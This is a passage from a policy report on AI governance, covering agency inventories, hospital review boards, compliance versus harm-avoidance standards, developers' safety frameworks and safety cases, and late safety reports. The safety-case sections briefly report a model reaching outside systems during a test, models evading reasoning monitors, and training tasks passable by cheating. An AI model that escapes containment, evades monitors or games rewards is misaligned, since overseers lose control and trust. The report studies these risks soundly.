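| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing, by its own account |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Monitoring and independent review of its one high-impact use |
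| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Information on appeals for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Nothing required, since the new label exempts them |

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce neither answered FedScoop nor posted updates. Shortly before the deadline, MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

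Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one in force, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that was not rated high-impact. Agencies had obtained year-long extensions for 206 uses under the previous administration's similar rules, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The drop may be partly because agencies no longer need permission to miss a requirement if they can decide it doesn't apply.

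The definition of high-impact AI makes it fairly easy for agencies to label a system as not high-impact. Agencies put 110 uses in a category for systems that looked high-impact but, on their own assessment, were not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who found many agencies arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. If an officer decides after seeing a tool's output, the agency can call the officer's judgement the principal basis, even if the officer nearly always follows the tool. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous rules, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Some of the labels may still be correct, since a general office assistant like Copilot doesn't obviously decide anyone's rights.

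Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safety information it had previously filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", a status that exempts small, short trials from the minimum practices, although the department said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department also retired some high-impact tools, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. Another retired tool, which screened job applicants' résumés, had been in use for only a few months.

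The department gave no reason for retiring them. The rule may have forced the department to act, but Wirtschafter guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't been useful. The deadline changed what agencies wrote in their inventories. Several also stopped using tools around the same time, but only the Department of Labor and NASA linked this, in general terms, to a failure to meet the rules.

### Hospitals that turned projects down

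Hospitals have published more about refusals. CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic network of about 150 hospitals in the United States, sends every AI proposal through three levels of review. Proposals go first to councils on data management and patient concerns, then to a committee of ethicists, clinicians, lawyers, security staff and others that examines the evidence, and finally to an executive committee. *What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) reported that by October 2025 the network had approved about 200 tools and rejected 15 proposals, most or all of them at the second level. Daniel Barchi, the network's chief information officer, said the reasons for rejection included doubts about clinical benefit, a vendor's use of data, and bias.

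Barchi has described one case in which CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on patient data, so the committee dropped it. By this account, a rule changed an existing plan, but Barchi's is the only public account of the case. His colleague Anita Ho, an ethics executive at CommonSpirit, has said something consistent with it. She said that reviewers had completely stopped some development work and vendor negotiations, for instance over privacy, according to Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025).

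By July 2026, CommonSpirit had 260 active tools and had rejected 17 proposals. That was about 60 more tools than nine months earlier, but only two more rejections. The committee may have become more lenient, or staff may have learned which ideas not to propose. The number of rejections isn't enough to tell which, and it leaves out proposals that the committee approved after changes.

Stanford Health Care has published its procedure in much more detail. It requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for use there. A data science team estimates costs, interviews clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems, and simulates how useful the system would be with the staff available. Staffing matters because an accurate warning does no good if nobody has time to act on it. An executive committee then decides which projects advance. Before a full launch, the team plans a "silent"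 trial, in which the model runs on real patients' data but staff don't see its output. The team can check whether the model works as expected without affecting anyone's care.

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports the first six assessments. Two projects advanced, and the paper gives financial reasons for holding back three of the others. A tool for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. A tool for keeping cancer patients out of the emergency department needed full-time nurses to contact about 700 people. A sepsis warning would have needed outside funding.

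The ethical reviewers raised concerns about all six projects, including the two that went ahead. One tool, for improving medical records and billing codes, could have increased patients' bills. The other screened for a disease of the arteries, partly to catch cases that doctors miss in patients who are not white or not male, but the data suggested that most of the patients it reached would be white. The committee tended to tolerate ethical concerns if staff could monitor the problem or fix it by changing how people used the tool. In these six cases, the procedure stopped projects because of poor value, not potential harm.

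Refusals to deploy are also rare in another hospital record. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a large health system whose governance process had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The retired tools had not failed, but the health system no longer needed them.

### What surveys and interviews add

Most of the wider evidence comes from managers describing their own organisations, and much of it concerns American healthcare. In a 2025 survey of health systems' finance chiefs, 70% reported some process for governing AI but only 18% reported a mature programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites another 2025 survey in which 84% of health systems had an AI steering committee and 10%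 had an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. The rest may keep a list by hand, which can easily fall out of date.

Testing shows a similar pattern. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* reports that 92% of respondents in a survey of healthcare organisations said they tested outside vendors' tools before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for it. Without one, "testing" could range from a careful study to watching the vendor's demonstration. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. These surveys measure whether a procedure exists or how widely staff apply it, so a manager can truthfully report having a committee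 even if it has never refused anything.

Employees can also bypass a standard by opening a public chatbot at work, which a deployer will miss if it reviews only the tools it buys. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024 and found that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some had put sensitive company information into public tools. Only two in five said that their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. People may under-report breaking rules, and some may not know the rules well enough to tell whether they broke them.

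Interviews with responsible-AI staff help explain why reviews have less effect than the written rules suggest. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people at technology companies whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that policies, daily practice and results did not match, which sociologists call "decoupling". The staff struggled to get attention because their companies organised work around product launches. Reviewers who raised a problem late were asking a product team to miss its launch date, and they often had no authority to insist.

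Managers also rewarded what they could measure, and the harms reviewers prevented don't appear in a product's figures. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that reviewers relied on to hear about projects in time. As a result, people who objected took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds. The study covers companies that build technology, so the pressure to launch may be weaker in a hospital that is buying software. It is also based on staff accounts rather than a sample of decisions, so it doesn't show how often a launch went ahead over an objection. Its findings do suggest checking whether a standard ensures that reviewers hear about a project early and requires someone outside the product team to approve it.

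### What a deployer cannot check

Even a deployer with strict reviewers depends on evidence the developer holds. Under Microsoft's chapter on outside applications, staff begin with the developer's documents on intended uses, capabilities and limitations. If the documents omit a weakness, the assessment may omit it too. A hospital usually can't inspect the data a vendor used to train a model, so it may not know whether patients like its own were well represented. It also can't see tests the vendor ran but chose not to report. *Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support* argues that suppliers of electronic health records cannot reassure hospitals merely by calling their opaque internal procedures robust.

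A deployer can fill part of the gap by testing the system on its own cases. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, built tools to monitor models' performance, particularly where vendors couldn't validate their results on its data, according to Becker's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*. Stanford's silent trials serve a similar purpose. Such testing works reasonably well for a model with a narrow job, such as predicting sepsis, because the hospital eventually learns which patients had it. It works less well for a general assistant, which staff may use for thousands of tasks, and it doesn't help with severe risks, because a hospital has neither the expertise nor any reason to test whether the model behind its scribe could help someone build a biological weapon.

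Contracts can cover some of what tests can't. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to bar vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. But a deployer generally can't inspect a vendor's systems to check whether it is complying. CommonSpirit could drop its scribe vendor because the vendor couldn't meet its terms, though it would have found it much harder to catch a vendor that agreed to those terms and then broke them.

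## How does a standard written for compliance differ from one written to avoid harm?

An organisation writes a compliance standard to show that it has met its legal or contractual duties. A harm-avoidance standard requires the organisation to act against foreseeable harm, whether or not the law does. Many policies contain elements of both, but OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a separate document for each purpose, which makes the two easier to compare.

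In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School drew this distinction between two kinds of company ethics programme. A compliance programme aims to prevent, detect and punish breaches of the law. Lawyers usually lead it, and it works largely by limiting employees' discretion. An integrity programme also keeps the company within the law, but managers lead it and ask employees to live up to standards the company has chosen.

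When Paine wrote, many American companies were setting up compliance programmes because federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 promised lower fines to firms that had one. She thought these programmes often missed the causes of misconduct. One of her examples was Sears, whose car repair shops were accused in more than 40 states in 1992 of selling customers unnecessary work. Paine blamed the pressure of the sales quotas and commissions that managers had given service staff more than any plan to cheat. A lawyer checking that staff knew the rule against fraud would have had no reason to question the quotas.

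The two kinds of standard differ on five points:

| | Compliance-oriented standard | Harm-avoidance standard |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A law or contract applies to the system | Someone foresees a harm or finds signs of one |
| Who carries the burden of proof | Anyone who objects must name a rule that the launch would break | Anyone who wants to launch must show that the risk is acceptable |
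| What happens where the rule is silent | The launch may go ahead | Someone must still assess the harm and decide |
| How far before release it applies | From the point the law sets, often sale or public release | From the point where harm becomes possible, which may be during training |
| What counts as success | The organisation can prove that it did its duty | The harm does not happen |

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot in a country where the law requires the bot to disclose that it is a machine and the company to protect users' data. During a trial, a researcher notices that some lonely users have started cancelling plans with friends to keep chatting. Under a compliance-oriented standard, the reviewer confirms that the disclosure and data protection meet the law and has no grounds to delay the launch. Under a harm-avoidance standard, the researcher's observation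 is enough to open a review, and the product team must fix the problem or explain why it isn't one. The team might argue that these users would have stayed at home anyway. That could be true, but a team with a launch date has an incentive to believe it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws such as California's act on frontier AI, and to serve as its public summary under the EU's code of practice. The company's legal department oversees changes to it, which fits Paine's description of a programme led by lawyers. OpenAI says its own approach, set out in the older Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond current law, but a comparison of the clauses only partly supports this claim.

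| Clause | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
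| Models covered | Those that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power | Frontier models and certain AI agents, whatever computing power they used |
| Internal deployment | "In some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight | Safeguards before large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity, and during development at Critical |
| Halt to development | None stated | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate protections |
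| If a rival releases a riskier model | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |

The legal document sets the lower threshold for severe harm. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet it, but would fall far short of the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold to give the gravest risks enough attention, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety measures. Neither document sets a probability of severe harm above which OpenAI must hold a model back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically lack numerical risk limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

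The legal document also lists more risks, but covers some of them in little detail. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the legal document includes a related risk, harmful manipulation, because the EU code names it. OpenAI has not set danger levels for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The list also includes nuclear weapons, but the relevant danger levels describe only biological and chemical threats.

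Loss of control is a more substantial addition. The legal document describes three levels of it. The second includes a model that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. In the Preparedness Framework, most such behaviour falls under the research categories, which have no threshold. OpenAI calls the new levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

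The Preparedness Framework requires much more than the legal document does for internal deployment. Suppose OpenAI's staff use an unreleased model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks. Once the model reaches High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards before staff can use it on a large scale. The legal document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has already deployed externally. It would cover this model only in some cases, and then only for the risk that the model circumvents oversight, so it might not cover misuse by an employee at all.

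This division matters because California can penalise a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the state's law, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. OpenAI's stricter rules on internal use and halting development are in the other document. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has good reason to promise only what it is sure to do, and the law does little to counteract this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing the reports that the new rules require, points out that California and New York make developers describe their precautions and keep to them, but set no minimum standard for them.

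### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic said the new document would be its framework for legal purposes, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law.

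Anthropic's compliance framework, like OpenAI's, covers some risks that the company's current voluntary scaling policy does not focus on, including cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. Both of Anthropic's documents cover sabotage by a model. The compliance framework sorts models into tiers by their abilities, whereas the scaling policy now relies on a non-binding roadmap and on risk reports, which also cover some models that only staff use.

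In November 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms of Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it with a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One criticism was that Anthropic had been the first company to create a weaker, alternative compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as biological filters so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

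The filters are a fair example of harm avoidance and may well show that Anthropic takes the risk seriously. But they don't address Calvin's point about what the legal document obliges Anthropic to do. His complaint about internal deployment also applies fairly well to OpenAI's legal document, which covers little internal use.

The law covers internal use to some extent. When it endorsed California's bill, Anthropic noted that developers would have to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. This reporting duty is weaker than a duty to have safeguards in place first, so a developer could comply while taking risks that its voluntary policy would not allow.

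The legal documents are stricter in some ways, however, so calling them weaker overall goes too far. OpenAI's sets a lower threshold for severe harm and doesn't let the company relax its rules because a rival has. Companies can also drop voluntary promises. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Two months later, it openly dropped its general commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, and the law did not prevent the change.

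### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Under a capability threshold, a model passes if the tests miss a dangerous ability. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the model is safe enough, so a lack of evidence either way counts against going ahead.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers. Anthropic sketched what safety cases might look like and wrote that they should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It also warned that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably unattainable.

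OpenAI turned to safety cases after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. A rule about public release could not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI was not releasing the model. In its guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

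The documentation has to cover whether training rewards bad behaviour, how staff contain the model, and how live monitoring catches misbehaviour during the run. To avoid rewarding bad behaviour, staff should look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, penalise the cheating, and track whether the model detects when it is being tested. To keep the model inside its closed training environment, staff attack that environment themselves to find gaps, and they keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes these measures in more detail.

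*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review the safety case for a training run. A colleague who did not write the case looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and drafts a dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations about a release. The run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The leaders in charge answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

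OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has seen before. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

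Critics disagree about how much this achieves. Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, and an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when safeguards stop it.

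Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore expects safety cases to rest on loose judgement. He thinks companies will be under heavy pressure to continue, so they will carry on much as before, but with a stamp of approval. He also objects that a check before deployment comes too late and does nothing about the theft of a company's methods. He would rather have the government restrict AI research directly, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use for it.

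The complaint about lateness only partly applies to OpenAI's guidelines, since they take effect during training. The complaint about judgement applies more strongly, because reversing the burden of proof only helps if the person judging the argument is willing to reject it. Westover was criticising a version in which outside auditors decide whether the argument is convincing, while at OpenAI the company's own executives hold the veto.

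OpenAI has since invited outsiders to examine some of the evidence. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to check claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

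At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would have.

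### Meta's chatbot standards

A policy can be clear, detailed and widely reviewed and still permit serious harm. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products (Willison, 2025).

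Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025). They also permitted false medical information and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) gives an example of an output the standards deemed acceptable, in which the chatbot described a child's body as "a work of art".

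Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document containing these rules, according to a letter to the company from Senator Markey's office that cites Reuters. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages about children an error. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta removed those passages only after Reuters had asked about them.

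It's hard to blame this on vague drafting, because the document had a specific rule about children, and the rule was wrong. A contractor who thought a romantic reply to a child was harmful would have found it listed as acceptable, so the detail may have made it harder to object. The report shows what Meta's rules permitted, but not how often its chatbots behaved that way or whether the rules were the cause. It does show that approval by an ethicist and several departments doesn't guarantee that anyone has asked whether a standard prevents harm.

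The detail did help when the document leaked, because Meta couldn't plausibly claim that its staff had misread a general principle, and it had specific sentences to delete.

### Whether legal rules become a ceiling

The main argument for compliance rules is that outsiders can check whether a company has followed them. OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to publishing material changes within 30 days and reviewing the document at least once a year, and anyone can see whether it has published a change on time. Nobody outside can check in the same way whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. But someone still has to do the checking, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation observes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the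 attorney general's suspicions.

Compliance rules could plausibly discourage a team from doing more than they require, because once every requirement is met, a manager can dismiss any further objection as outside the rules. This is the usual worry about such rules, but there is little evidence so far that it happens at AI developers. OpenAI published its training guidelines four months after its legal framework, and the guidelines go well beyond it. Anthropic did weaken its voluntary policy soon after California's law took effect, but Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company gave competition and the political climate in Washington as its reasons. Nothing suggests that Anthropic felt it could do less because it had a legal framework.

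A company that writes its own standard to avoid harm can cover risks that legislators have not thought of, as OpenAI did when it extended its precautions to training. It can also remove a risk from its list or decide that an ambiguous result is good enough. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework by applying criteria it had written itself, but it could not remove a risk from the EU code's list in the same way.

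Gary Weaver and Linda Treviño, in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999), surveyed staff at a large financial services company on how far they saw its ethics programme as affirming shared values, and how far they saw it as a matter of rules and discipline. Employees who saw it as values-oriented did better on all seven outcomes in the study, including commitment to the company and willingness to seek advice on ethical questions. Seeing it as compliance-oriented was associated with only four of the seven. The combination of the two was linked to willingness to report misconduct.

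The survey covered one company at one time, so it can't establish that the programme caused these attitudes. Employees who already liked their employer may have answered all the questions favourably. The survey also measured what employees said about themselves and their workplace, not harm to customers. Still, willingness to report misconduct is especially important for AI developers, because enforcement of California's law relies partly on whistleblowers. The survey gives a company some reason to keep both kinds of standard if it wants employees to report misconduct.

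## Do companies do what their policies say?

Outsiders can only partly tell whether companies follow their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few people outside the developers have checked whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard outside audit. Researchers have scored what the documents promise and what companies disclose about their conduct. Journalists and campaign groups have also caught developers releasing models without the safety reports they had promised. Most known failures are of this kind, probably because outsiders can easily spot a missing report but wouldn't know if a company skipped a test.

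### What the documents promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a framework states the greatest risk the company will accept. The researchers scored the frameworks on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and weighted the criteria by importance. Four areas counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

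Anthropic came first with 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI for businesses, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks it assessed, from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

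The study also found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by briefly considering one and deciding against it. The frameworks also often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

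A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, concerned wording of this kind. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity, which under its framework calls for safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. Critics said that OpenAI had not met this requirement. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the campaign group the Midas Project, reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found the wording clear. No outside body could settle the disagreement before the release.

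Anyone checking a company's conduct also needs the right version of the document. Zhu found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same web address or version label.

### What companies disclose about their conduct

Wang and colleagues studied the White House commitments by looking at the conduct companies disclosed rather than at wording. They took their thirty indicators verbatim from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

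OpenAI scored highest of the sixteen companies, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had only about five months to act and publish before the cut-off. The top six companies, each scoring at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

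Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. This may reflect secrecy as much as poor security, because a company has good reason not to publish how it guards against theft by its own staff. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the signatories also developed few models, so they had few weights to protect.

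A high score isn't conclusive either, because the researchers relied on the company's own account. A company that describes a security programme on its website may run it badly.

### Why a good document is not the same as good conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades both companies' policies and what they do in practice. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew about and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades.

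One of the six areas covers published safety frameworks. Two others deal mainly with what companies do. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company has run on its main models, and "current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the company's record of serious incidents.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall, all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
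| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Companies with better frameworks tend to do better in other areas, but there are exceptions. xAI got a higher grade for frameworks than Alibaba Cloud because it has published one and Alibaba Cloud has not. But xAI failed on current harms, while Alibaba Cloud got a C-. The reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse images of children on a large scale. A framework for catastrophic risks doesn't normally cover such images, so xAI could have followed its framework fully and still failed.

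Meta's treatment of staff who raise concerns also differs from its policy. The Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

A company's ranking can also depend on what is measured. SaferAI read only the frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considers evidence such as safety research and system cards, and it gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both rankings could be right, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on how it would model risks and monitor its products after release, while Google DeepMind had done more of the other work that AI Lab Watch considers.

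SaferAI did not assess whether the procedures in a framework were good or whether anyone followed them. A careless company with an excellent document would therefore score higher than a careful one that writes little down. SaferAI acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. A company can also improve its record of compliance by promising less, since it cannot break a pledge it has withdrawn. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause.

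Companies may also have failures that their frameworks don't cover. In July 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and Grok began making frequent antisemitic comments. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that the framework xAI published the following month didn't describe any measures to prevent such changes. Following that framework perfectly would not have prevented a repeat.

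The index's reviewers found gaps in every company's conduct. None had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its staff's use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

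The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what individual companies report for the index and has to assume that it is true. Two of the index's indicators also partly measure cooperation with the Institute and agreement with its views. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

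### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without a system card. At the White House in 2023, it had agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and that these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". In Seoul in May 2024, it had also promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House promise almost certainly applied, because Google was advertising the model as ahead of its competitors on common benchmarks.

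Google gave two explanations. On 2 April it told Fortune magazine that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. This is a weak excuse, because anyone could use the model free of charge and the label did not limit what they could do with it.

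Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model.

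Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among those that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. However, it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the first would probably assume the government had tested the model before its release.

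Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reports, so Google had some basis for arguing that it had kept its word. Still, for three weeks people were using what may have been the world's most capable model without any published safety test results. Google says it did the tests on time. If so, the lapse was in reporting rather than testing, but outsiders could not confirm this at the time.

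In February 2026, Google faced a similar complaint over an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google had again released a leading model before publishing its safety report.

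### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

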